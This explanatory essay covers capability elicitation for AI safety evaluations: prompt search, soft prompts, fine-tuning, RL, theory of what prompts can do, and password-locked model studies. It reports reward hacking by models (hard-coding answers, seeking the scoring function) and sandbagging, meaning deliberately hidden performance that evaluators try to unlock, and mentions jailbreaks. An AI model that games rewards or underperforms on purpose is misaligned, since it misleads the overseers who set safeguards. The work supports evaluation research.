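# Prompt Search and Fine-Tuning as Ways to Find Out What an AI Model Can Do

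## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to perform a task as well as it can. Evaluators mostly practise it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, and mostly for safety reasons. Before a company releases a model, someone should know whether it could break into a corporate network on its own or help a novice make a biological weapon. To find out, evaluators can search for an input that brings out the ability without changing the model, or they can train the model further and then test it. Searching for inputs is cheaper, and evaluators outside the company often have no other option, but it may miss abilities that training would have revealed.

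### Why a failed test proves little

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and several other developers have published safety frameworks that name capabilities too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, gives as a typical example the ability to seriously help people with only basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model tests below the threshold for such a capability, the developer may release it with lighter protection. An overestimate leads the company to add some unnecessary safeguards, while an underestimate could give the capability to anyone with an account. So evaluators want an upper estimate of how well the model could do if someone competent tried hard to make it succeed, and its average performance under ordinary conditions is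 a poor guide to that.

Tests do not readily supply such a figure. A model that completes a task honestly can do it, but a failure shows only that one attempt failed with one prompt, one set of tools and one budget. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests cyberattacks on a simulated network called The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that the institute tested could finish it on a budget below 30 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures and could easily have mistaken them for a limit of the models. There is also no obvious budget at which to stop. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, reports that each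 tenfold increase in the computing budget brought roughly the same improvement in performance, with no plateau observed.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. This seems logically right, but some failures are much better evidence of a limit than others. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them. If a software bug cuts off the task instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds, a little work would remove the obstacle, so METR tells evaluators to fix it or count the run as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, and serious attempts to fix this on practice tasks have not helped, the run still counts as a failure. Other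 cases are less clear, such as a model that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget, because a fix that helps on one task may hurt on another. METR offered this guidance as informed guesswork and had not yet tested whether the categories behave as it expected.

Refusals matter especially in dangerous domains, because a model that refuses to answer questions about pathogens gets the same score as one that can't answer them. Developers therefore keep and evaluate helpful-only models, which are versions that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. The Frontier Model Forum calls them low-refusal models and reasons that even people with few resources can get round refusals with jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training) or basic fine-tuning. A helpful-only model can still underperform if its prompt is bad.

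### Ways of getting more from a model

The simplest method requires only sending text and reading the reply. An evaluator writes clearer instructions, asks the model to break the problem into steps, or puts a few worked examples before the question. The evaluator can also provide tools such as a command line, take the best of several attempts, or embed the model in a scaffold, a program that calls it repeatedly and feeds the results back. None of this changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. The gains can still be large. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques helped as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

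In automated text search, a program tries a prompt on example tasks, scores the answers, has a language model revise the prompt based on the mistakes, keeps the revision if the score improves, and repeats the process. GRACE, the method in *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), also has a language model compress the prompt, with instructions to remove anything verbose, ambiguous or unlikely to generalize. When the researchers paraphrased the instructions for updating prompts, the average score over five tasks stayed within about 0.2 points of the original 94.1. This kind of search requires a way to score answers but does not require access to the model's internals.

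A soft prompt is a sequence of adjustable vectors placed in front of the question. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. Ordinary text can produce only the embeddings of tokens in the vocabulary, but the vectors in a soft prompt can take other values and need not correspond to any words. An evaluator might use 20 vectors, which gives 81,920 numbers to adjust. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each number would affect the probability of the desired answer, changes every number slightly to raise that probability, and repeats. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) proposes using soft prompts to measure how far a model is from a given behaviour, and demonstrates the idea on natural language, chess and pathfinding.

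Supervised fine-tuning can use the same objective, making the desired answers more probable, but it changes the weights. The trainer supplies demonstrations, and gradient descent fits the model to them. Because adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory and compute, many people train low-rank adapters instead. For a weight matrix W, the trainer freezes W and learns two thin matrices B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA (up to a scaling constant). If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 64, the trainer adjusts about 524,000 numbers, roughly 3% of the 16.8 million in W.

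Reinforcement learning (RL) does not use demonstrations. The model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, a program or another model scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. This suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer but cannot easily write one. However, if the model never succeeds, the algorithm has no success to reinforce. People often combine RL with training on demonstrations. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), a study of text classification, trained a rank-64 adapter for a model of 4 billion parameters, merged it into the weights, and then ran 260 steps of RL. The prompt searches in the same study used only 180 examples for the search and 400 for checking the candidate prompts.

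RL optimizes the reward, which is only a stand-in for the task. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing what its designers intended. AISI lists cases in which models looked for the scoring function, searched the web for existing solutions, or hard-coded the answers to programming tasks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a research problem that involved judging whether answers to mathematics questions were correct. The agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a question was often right, which let them skip the problem they were meant to study. A prompt search also maximizes a score, so it can exploit flaws in the same way. Someone might therefore use it deliberately to look for flaws in a reward before starting a training run.

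How much of this an evaluator can use depends on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. Black-box access allows evaluators to query the model and see its outputs, and can include a helpful-only version. Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, such as the probabilities of output tokens, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. White-box access adds gradients and lets evaluators define their own training objective. Methods do not match these levels neatly. A soft prompt needs gradients even though it leaves the weights unchanged, while a company can offer fine-tuning as a hosted service without revealing the model's internals. When the paper was written, in January 2026, outside evaluators often had only black-box access, and they had little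 time. Two of them got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

### Three senses of "can"

The question of whether a model can translate French might be about what the model does by default, what it would do with the right prompt, or what it could do after further training. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines useful terms for this. The paper tests elicitation methods on models that perform well only when the prompt contains a secret string. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, and a prompt is reasonable only if it does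 not itself supply the ability. Telling the model to act as a professional translator meets this condition, but pasting in a French–English dictionary does not, because much of the knowledge would then come from the dictionary.

Some prompts fall between the persona and the dictionary. Ten translated word pairs may only show the model what format to use, or they may contain the words on the test. A long prompt that an automated search has built from hundreds of mistakes is even harder to classify. METR sorts failures using a similar distinction that is easier to apply. It counts a failure as a fixable defect of the prompt if the model lacked a fact that would help on every task, such as today's date, and as a real limitation of the model if it lacked a hint that only one task requires.

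Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability *hidden* from an evaluator when some reasonable prompt would bring it out but the evaluator does not know which one. Hidden and absent capabilities can look the same to an evaluator. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes this point about models before fine-tuning, where two models may have identical scores although only one has the relevant ability latent in its weights. The abilities a model could have after training are an even wider category. They include abilities that fine-tuning would easily bring out, which Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately do not count as ones the model already has, and abilities that training would teach from scratch.

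Which sense matters depends on who might misuse the model. Users with ordinary access see the default behaviour first, but a popular model has many users trying many prompts, so the sensible ceiling for them is whatever some reasonable prompt would bring out. (A user can also paste in the dictionary, but then part of the danger comes from the dictionary.) A customer with fine-tuning access can also bring out what training makes possible, within the methods and data that the provider permits. Charnock and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which customers could fine-tune through Microsoft's Azure service. Anyone with open weights, which the developer has published for download, can use every method described above, with no provider to filter the data or close the account. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), these are the models whose worst-case capabilities a prompt-based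 evaluation is most likely to miss. A closed model can end up in the same position if somebody steals it.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European code requires developers who sign it to use elicitation methods that minimise underestimates of capability and match what potential misusers could manage. Its examples of suitable measures include prompt engineering and fine-tuning.

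### Performance gap recovered

To compare prompt search with training, one needs a common scale. The usual choice is performance gap recovered, the share of the improvement from training that another method achieves:

performance gap recovered = (search score − baseline score) / (trained score − baseline score)

Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of tasks with a plain prompt, 50% with the best prompt a search can find, and 60% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning gained 40 percentage points over the plain prompt and the search gained 30, so the search recovered 30/40, or 0.75, of the gap.

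*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure to find out how well a strong model would do if it learned from the error-prone labels of a weaker one. The baseline was the weak model's score, and the ceiling was the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Prompt search uses a different baseline and ceiling, so a value of 0.75 in one literature can't be compared with a value of 0.75 in the other.

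A ratio can also mislead about risk. If the developer's threshold in the example were 55%, a search that recovered three quarters of the gap would still misclassify the model. When training gains little, the denominator is small, so a small sampling error can change the ratio substantially. With a baseline of 20% and a trained score of 22%, an error of one percentage point in the search score changes the ratio by 0.5.

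The measure can fall below 0 or rise above 1, even though its name suggests a share. A search that reached 70% in the example would score 1.25, and a prompt that did worse than the plain one would score below zero. If training leaves the model worse than the baseline, the measure is no longer meaningful, as *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes for the original setting. The trained score is not a natural ceiling, because it comes from one training run and depends on the method, data and budget chosen for that run.

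That choice can matter a great deal. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) trained the same model in two ways. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains the model on its own good attempts at each problem. GRPO, a popular RL algorithm, compares several rollouts on the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO reached 77.8% on the main test, while rejection sampling reached 66.9%, no better than the untrained model, even with the best of nine configurations. GRPO still led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other sets of training problems, where both methods used the same number of rollouts. If a prompt search on that model reached 72%, and the baseline were 66.9%, the search would have recovered about 0.47 of the gap between the baseline and GRPO. With rejection sampling as the reference instead, the gap would be zero, so the formula would divide by zero.

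## What theory says a prompt can make a fixed model do

When a prompt search recovers little of the gap, it may have missed a good prompt, or none may exist. Theory can in principle separate these cases by working out which behaviours prompts can produce while the weights stay fixed. Some published theorems show that a prompt cannot redirect a model's attention within the text that follows it. Others show that a suitable prompt can make a fixed transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, approximate any continuous function. These results are compatible because the mathematician chooses the weights for the second kind of theorem, whereas an evaluator has to take the weights as they are.

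### What a prefix does to attention

A transformer updates its token vectors layer by layer. Within a layer, an attention head gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions. If x_i is the vector at position i and H is a matrix learned in training, the weight that position i puts on position j is, leaving out a scaling constant,

A_ij = exp(x_iᵀ H x_j) / Σ_r exp(x_iᵀ H x_r)

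The denominator adds up the same expression over all positions r, so the weights sum to 1.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what changes when someone puts an extra vector s in front of the text. The numerator for two content tokens does not contain s, so it stays the same. The denominator gains one term, exp(x_iᵀ H s). If position i now puts a share a_i of its attention on s, its weight on every content token shrinks by the same factor:

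A_ij with prefix = (1 − a_i) × A_ij

Suppose the word "tomato" puts 60% of its attention on "salad" and 20% on "fresh". A prefix that takes half of the attention leaves 30% and 10%, so the ratio is still three to one. Fine-tuning can change the ratio by changing H.

The head's output changes just as simply. If t_i was the output without the prefix, and W is the matrix that the head applies to each vector before averaging, then

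t_i with prefix = a_i × W s + (1 − a_i) × t_i

The vector W s is the same for every text, and the text affects only how much of it the head mixes in. A prefix of n vectors can add a mixture of n such terms. But in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the proportions of the mixture hardly changed between inputs, so even a long prefix pushed the output in a nearly constant direction.

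These equations describe prefix-tuning, which places adjustable vectors in front of the text at every layer. The result also covers the methods that evaluators use more often, because a text prompt is a soft prompt whose vectors are token embeddings, and a soft prompt is equivalent to a prefix made of the vectors that the model would compute at those positions. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the equivalence between soft prompts and prefixes depends on causal masking, where each token attends only to earlier ones. Chatbots generally use causal masking. In a model that reads in both directions and has at least two layers, the equivalence fails because the prompt's own vectors depend on the text after it. Instructions placed after the question raise a similar problem, and Petrov and colleagues leave open whether they can do more than instructions placed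 before it.

The restriction is exact only for a single layer with given inputs. A prefix shifts the first layer's outputs, which are the second layer's inputs, so it can change attention in the second layer. Petrov and colleagues worked out the algebra for two attention layers with nothing between them. The prefix adds terms to the attention score that depend on the content of one token or the other, but the term that depends on both together keeps its original form, up to rescaling. Fine-tuning can change that term as well. For deeper networks, they offered arguments and experiments but no proof. They called soft prompting and prefix-tuning "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning in the first version of the paper, from October 2023, but changed this to "potentially less expressive" in the version published in 2024.

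Their experiments used very small transformers. One had a single layer and a single head, and sorted ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a one-vector prefix left its accuracy on that task at 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix did not reverse this. Prefixes worked much better when the model already had the skill. The researchers trained another small model on a mixture of four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two) without indicating which task to do. It got each one right about a quarter of the time, and a prefix trained for any one task raised that to between 90% and 98%.

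Prefixes could also combine skills. With a learned ten-vector prefix, a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks could sort the digits and then add one with 93% accuracy, although it had never seen the two tasks together. Its accuracy was only 1% at counting how often each digit occurs, which needs a different kind of attention. The number of adjustable parameters alone does not explain this failure, because a four-layer model learned to count with 92% accuracy using a rank-1 adapter but scored 0% using a prefix with the same number of parameters.

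It is unclear how far this carries over to a large language model, which was trained on so much text that it may already contain most useful attention patterns. Gradient descent's failures to find a prefix for counting also don't prove that none exists. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes in large language models changed the attention pattern significantly, and more so as they grew longer, yet still performed badly. The paper emphasises another difficulty, that the same vector has to attract attention and also determine what the head adds to its output. These results don't contradict the equation for a single layer, but they suggest that it is not the main reason prefixes do poorly in practice.

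### Transformers built to be prompted

The universality theorems assume that the theorist can choose the model's weights. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang and colleagues, 2023) constructs a specific transformer that soft prompts can steer to approximate, within a chosen error, any function whose outputs change no faster than some fixed rate. As Petrov and colleagues describe the construction, it divides inputs and outputs into finitely many cells, lists every possible function between them, and hard-codes the list into the weights. The prompt then selects an entry. For transformers not designed this way, Wang and colleagues also prove a condition under which prompt tuning cannot learn certain datasets whose examples share output tokens, and a lower bound on the number of prompt parameters needed to memorise arbitrary functions.

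*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) shows that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function on a sphere, given enough prefix vectors and sharp enough attention weighting. Each prefix vector acts as a control point with a location and a value. The head gives more weight to the values of points closer to the input, so its output interpolates between the stored values. The paper constructs the model's weights by hand, although its title calls the transformer pretrained.

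For an error of ε on a sphere of dimension m, where m is at least 8, the theorem guarantees success with a prefix whose length grows as ε to the power −(10 + 14m + 4m²). At m = 8 the exponent is −378, so one extra decimal place of accuracy multiplies the guaranteed length by 10^378. This is only an upper bound on the length needed, so shorter prefixes might also work. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) calculates that another construction in the literature needs a prompt longer than 10^(10^640) to memorise two pairs of inputs and outputs. The number of tokens needed also depends heavily on the architecture. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) greatly reduces it by replacing the activation function in the first layer with one that suits the proof.

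A prefix can't change the relative attention among content tokens, but Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, a doctoral thesis that includes both results, explains that universality does not require such a change, because the head can read the function out of the prefix. The 2023 paper gives an example. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^V rules that assign one output token to each input token, and a single ordinary prompt token can select at most V of them. Petrov and colleagues built a transformer in which a single soft vector can select any of them. The vector has V entries, each encoding the answer for one input token, and the model looks up the answer there.

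Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a soft prompt can make a single attention layer with random, untrained weights approximate any function that meets a standard smoothness condition. The prompted layer imitates a classical statistical method that averages stored examples, giving more weight to those closest to the query. This requires some combination of a longer prompt, larger numbers in the prompt and a wider network.

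By the standard of Greenblatt and colleagues, a prompt that makes a random network perform a task is not reasonable, because the prompt supplies the ability. A universality theorem therefore cannot show that a model has a capability. In a capability evaluation, a long enough soft prompt could make a model look more capable than it is.

Some constructions don't store the answers one by one. *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation* treats the prompt as a program and the fixed transformer as its interpreter, and shows that prompts for simple subprograms can make the same transformer run their composition. Like a Python interpreter, the transformer can run any program, but someone has to write the program first.

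### Prompts as evidence about the task

Pretraining does not aim at any of these constructions. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, start from what it does aim at, the prediction of sequences from many sources. A network that does this well learns to infer the source from what it has read so far. In the ideal case it becomes a Bayesian predictor:

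P(next token | text so far) = Σ_τ P(next token | τ, text so far) × P(τ | text so far)

Here τ ranges over the tasks or sources in the pretraining data. A prompt, which is extra text at the start, can change the probability the network assigns to each task, but it can't add a task or change what the network would predict given the task.

Suppose a network has been trained on sequences of flips from coins of every possible bias, all equally common. A prompt with 200 heads and 800 tails will make it imitate a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Its predicted chance of heads will be about 20% and will hardly change over the next few flips.

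Suppose the target is a box with two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, and each sequence uses one coin picked at random. The correct probability of heads starts at 50%, rises to 79% after three heads in a row, and never passes 80%. Without a prompt, the network's predictions are close for the first three flips but then overshoot, reaching 92% after ten heads. A prompt of 100 heads and 100 tails prevents the overshoot, but it leaves the prediction at 52% after those ten heads. Prompts of intermediate length reduce one error but increase the other. No sequence of flips can fix this, because it leaves the network's probability distribution over the coin's bias with at most one peak, and matching the box requires two. A prompt also can't make the network predict correctly for coins unlike any in its training. If the training coins all had biases between 40% and 60%,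 no number of heads would raise the prediction above 60%.

Genewein and colleagues derive general criteria for when a model given the best prompt can match the best predictor for the target task, and identify limits that only changing the weights can overcome. On this account, "answer as an expert chemist" works because the model has learned to predict expert answers, among other things, and the instruction makes them more probable. The theory explains what sort of thing a prompt can fail to do. But real language models only approximate the ideal predictor, and nobody can list the tasks in their pretraining data, so the theory gives an evaluator no practical way to check whether a prompt could get a model to do a particular dangerous task.

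Soft prompts fit this account less well, because their vectors lie outside the vocabulary and so could not have appeared as evidence in training. Genewein and colleagues tested transformers and LSTMs, an older, recurrent type of network. They found that soft prefixes could be effective even in untrained networks, which have no learned knowledge to condition on, because the vectors change the internal activations in ways that ordinary tokens cannot.

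### How many behaviours a prompt can select

Counting the possible prompts gives a cruder limit, but one that holds for every model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.61 bits, so a prompt of exactly 1,000 tokens carries at most about 16,610 bits. If the weights are fixed, prompts of that length can therefore produce at most about 2^16,610 different behaviours. This limit holds even with random sampling if a behaviour means a full set of output probabilities. The same calculation works for the other methods if each adjustable number takes 16 bits.

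| What the evaluator adjusts | Size | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 16,610 bits |
| Soft prompt | 20 vectors of 4,096 numbers | 1.3 million bits |
| Low-rank adapter on one matrix | rank 64, matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 | 8.4 million bits |
| Low-rank adapters on 128 such matrices | rank 64 each | 1.07 billion bits |

The ordering depends on the sizes chosen. A soft prompt of 1,000 vectors would have room for 66 million bits, far more than the adapter on one matrix. Models can use at least some of the extra room that soft prompts have over prompts made of tokens. Petrov and colleagues tried each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary of LLaMA-7B, an open-weight model, as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different completions. By adjusting a single soft vector, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences, without trying to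 find them all.

Suppose someone wants a prompt that makes a model give a chosen set of yes-or-no answers to 20,000 unrelated questions. There are 2^20,000 possible sets of answers, and a 1,000-token prompt can select at most 2^16,610 of them, so nearly all are out of reach of prompts that long, whatever the model. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of argument. Because there are fewer short prompts than long answers, they prove that, for any transformer and any question, some sufficiently long answers cannot be brought out by a much shorter prompt.

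But an evaluator doesn't want arbitrary answers. The few tokens in "Answer as an expert chemist" affect the answers to all 20,000 questions at once in a model with the relevant knowledge. The number of possible prompts limits how many behaviours prompting can select, but the model's weights determine which behaviours those are. This is why the rank-1 adapter could learn to count digits while a prefix of the same size could not. Researchers have improved models by training as few as 10 to 100 parameters. A hundred 16-bit parameters carry at most 1,600 bits, which would fit into 97 tokens of text, but there may be no 97-token prompt that has the same effect.

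Yu and colleagues also prove limits that depend on prompt length. If a prompt is much shorter than a very long answer, it can barely change the model's average error over that answer, because the prompt receives a shrinking share of attention as the answer grows. If the prompt is vastly longer than the answer, it outweighs the question, and the model treats all questions with the same length and last token almost alike. The length thresholds in these theorems depend on the transformer and could be enormous. Attention weights are exponential in the scores, so a prompt token whose score is 10 points higher than the rest gets as much attention as about 22,000 ordinary tokens. I don't expect an evaluator to learn much from these theorems about prompts of normal length.

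### What a method can represent and what a search finds

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) offers a framework for comparing prompts, weight updates and selection among sampled outputs. A policy assigns a probability to each possible output for each input. Each method can represent a certain class of policies within a given budget, such as a maximum prompt length, a number of samples or an amount of training compute. If one class contains another, the best policy in the larger class scores at least as well as the best in the smaller. The worst exploit in the larger class is also at least as bad, as measured by the proxy gap, which is a policy's measured score minus its true performance.

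Wahi points out that the claim that training can represent everything prompting can needs an argument for the particular architecture and budget. An adapter on one matrix, for example, may be unable to reproduce the effect of every 1,000-token prompt. Even where one class of policies contains the other, a search through the larger class may miss a policy that a search through the smaller one finds quickly. A prompt search can therefore beat a training run, and recover more than 100% of the performance gap, without contradicting any theorem about expressiveness.

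For selection there is a precise bound on how far a policy can move. In best-of-n sampling, the model produces n outputs and the evaluator keeps the one with the highest score. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities. Wahi cites a proof by Beirami and colleagues that it is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

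The formula is easiest to derive when scores vary continuously, so that there are no ties. An output's rank u among the model's ordinary outputs runs from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Ordinary outputs have a uniform density of 1 over u, and the best of n has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under the best-of-n distribution, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula. At n = 100, the divergence is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats (5.2 bits).

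Best-of-n can also raise the probability of any behaviour by at most a factor of n. If each selection picks from 100 samples, a behaviour that the model shows once in a million attempts will turn up at most once in 10,000 selections. Prompts have no comparable limit. A one-line instruction might make a one-in-a-million behaviour nearly certain, which takes a divergence of almost 14 nats, while pages of added text may change nothing. So, as Wahi notes, capping prompt length does not usefully limit how much behaviour can change.

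Distance is a poor guide to whether a search will find exploits. Wahi calculates an example with five possible outputs and a prompt-like method that can only tilt their probabilities one way or the other, by a limited amount. True performance started at 0.31. When the scoring rule overrated an output with a starting probability of 0.5%, best-of-n eventually concentrated on that output and true performance fell to 0.10, while the prompt-like method ended at 0.60. When the rule instead overrated a worthless output with a starting probability of 50%, the prompt-like method exploited it and true performance fell to 0.04. Wahi chose these numbers by hand, so they aren't evidence of how often real prompts find exploits, but they show how a search with limited reach could miss a rare exploit and still find a common one.

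Finding a good prompt can be hard even when one exists. Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some text prompt of limited length brings a given transformer's error on given examples below a target, even with a single example. They start from 3-SAT, a standard puzzle of assigning true or false to variables so that a list of conditions is met, and construct a transformer and a task for which a good prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case of the prompt problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size. This is a worst-case result that uses a transformer designed to encode the puzzle. Good prompts for trained models are often much easier to find. For example, "translate this into French" works without any search.

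A search also has to find a prompt that works beyond the examples it used. Yu and colleagues give a guarantee that covers every prompt up to a given length. For prompts of up to 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, their formula requires about 9.3 million examples to ensure, with 95% confidence, that the success rate on the examples is within 10 percentage points of the true rate. Real prompt searches use a few hundred. Evaluators can avoid needing so many by fixing the prompt first and then testing it on fresh questions. A standard inequality for averages then requires only about 185 questions for the same accuracy and confidence.

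A prompt that elicits a capability can exist and still be very hard to find, as the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues show. If the password were ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there would be 10^50 candidates, far too many to search by guessing. An optimizer could do better only if near misses scored slightly higher than other strings, or if some very different prompt also unlocked the model. No expressiveness theorem establishes whether either condition holds for a trained model.

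## Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities

Greenblatt and colleagues studied password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a secret string. They tried to recover this performance without the password. Because they could also test the models with the password, they knew how much performance there was to recover and could tell a missed ability from an absent one.

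### How to lock a model

Locking requires good and bad answers to the same kind of question. The good answers usually come from a capable model that the researchers have fine-tuned for the task (the strong policy), and the bad ones from a much smaller model (the weak policy). If x is a question, the training set contains two kinds of example:

- x → the weak policy's answer
- password + x + password → the strong policy's answer

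Supervised fine-tuning then teaches one capable model to imitate both. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the researchers put other text where the password would go, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that the model would not treat just any extra sentence as the password.

Performance gap recovered uses the locked model's score without the password as the baseline and its score with the password as the ceiling. Unlike a score obtained through training, this ceiling doesn't depend on how well someone carried out the training being tested.

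The main experiments covered four tasks:

| Task | Problems | Model to lock | Weak model | Good demonstrations for unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek 7B (code version) | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek 7B (mathematics version) | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | 3,726 | DeepSeek 7B (code version) | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's explanations |
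| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

The researchers used separate problems for locking, unlocking and testing. They also fine-tuned the weak models to imitate the strong policy's answers, because a small untuned model often doesn't really attempt the task. A fifth task, applying sequences of simple functions to digits, let them train tiny models from scratch.

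### What a few demonstrations recover

On the three tasks that require a written answer, supervised fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations weren't much better than four. The model saw each demonstration many times. With only one, training made 256, 512 or 1,024 passes over it, and the researchers reported whichever number gave the best test score. This favours the method slightly, but choosing among only three options can't account for much of the effect.

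Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a one-letter answer gives the model less information than a whole program or proof and is easier to memorise.

On code critiques, the model trained on GPT-4's explanations never scored as high as it did with the password, however many explanations it saw. The strong policy for this task had been trained with reinforcement learning, and its answers had become better than GPT-4's explanations. When the researchers trained the model on the strong policy's own answers instead, the gap nearly closed, so the shortfall came mainly from GPT-4's explanations.

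Poor demonstrations caused a similar problem on other tasks. The researchers trained the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, which was better than the weak policy but often wrong. The locked models became more accurate than Llama-7B, probably because they could not fully imitate its errors, but they often still scored well below what they achieved with the password. More demonstrations of the same quality didn't fix this.

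Greenblatt and colleagues connect this result to Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3. Anthropic had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude, then tested it for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If Claude 3 could do better than the earlier version, this training might not have shown by how much. The researchers say their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such an evaluation. The result does not show that Anthropic underestimated Claude 3.

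A later experiment found the same efficiency in a model ten times as large. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (sandbagging means deliberately underperforming), Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) locked two copies of Llama-3.3-70B so that, without a password, they imitated the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One copy underperformed on many tasks and the other only on small hacking challenges. Training on one successful transcript from a stronger model raised performance to at least the level reached with the password on every task where a copy underperformed.

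Training often raised scores above those reached with the password. On the hacking challenges, the password raised the second copy's score by 13 percentage points, while training on one transcript raised it by 35. The password score is therefore the upper limit on what the lock hides, but training can raise the score above it. Models without any lock improved too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and most approached 100% at tic-tac-toe, where the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning moves it had seen. A large gain from one demonstration is therefore not enough to show that the model already had the ability.

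### Transfer to other subjects and passwords

An evaluator may have good demonstrations for only part of a task. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore unlocked models with 512 demonstrations from one domain and tested them on the others. In mathematics, they divided the problems by subject or by difficulty, and demonstrations from one part worked as well as demonstrations from the whole range. A model locked on both code and mathematics also recovered on both when the researchers trained it on only one. Transfer on the multiple-choice exam was usually good but varied with the subject.

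Giving each domain its own password made little difference. This is more surprising, since the model could in principle have learned to answer well in biology while remaining locked in law. The researchers think correct answers in general are more salient to the model than correct answers in one subject. However, separate passwords worked less reliably. Models with them did better than they should have without a password and worse with the right one, especially when the domains were hard to tell apart.

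In one variation, the trigger was the problem's language and formula format instead of a password. The model gave good answers to English problems with formulas in LaTeX and bad answers to Spanish problems with formulas in plain text. A few good answers in Spanish were enough to unlock it, although the training that locked it had included none.

These results come from models locked in every domain tested. Taylor and colleagues found that whether training on one task improved performance on others depended on how widely a model was locked. Training on one science transcript raised the hacking score of a Llama copy that underperformed on many tasks by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. When a copy was locked only on hacking, training on other tasks had almost no effect on its hacking score. A transcript from a general reasoning test raised that copy's score on the same test by 7 points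 but did not raise its hacking score. Evaluators who train a model on a harmless substitute for a dangerous task therefore can't assume that its performance on the dangerous task will also improve.

### Rewards without demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock the models with reinforcement learning, mainly a method called expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the locked model answered 640 problems once, a checker graded the answers, and the model trained on the best 64.

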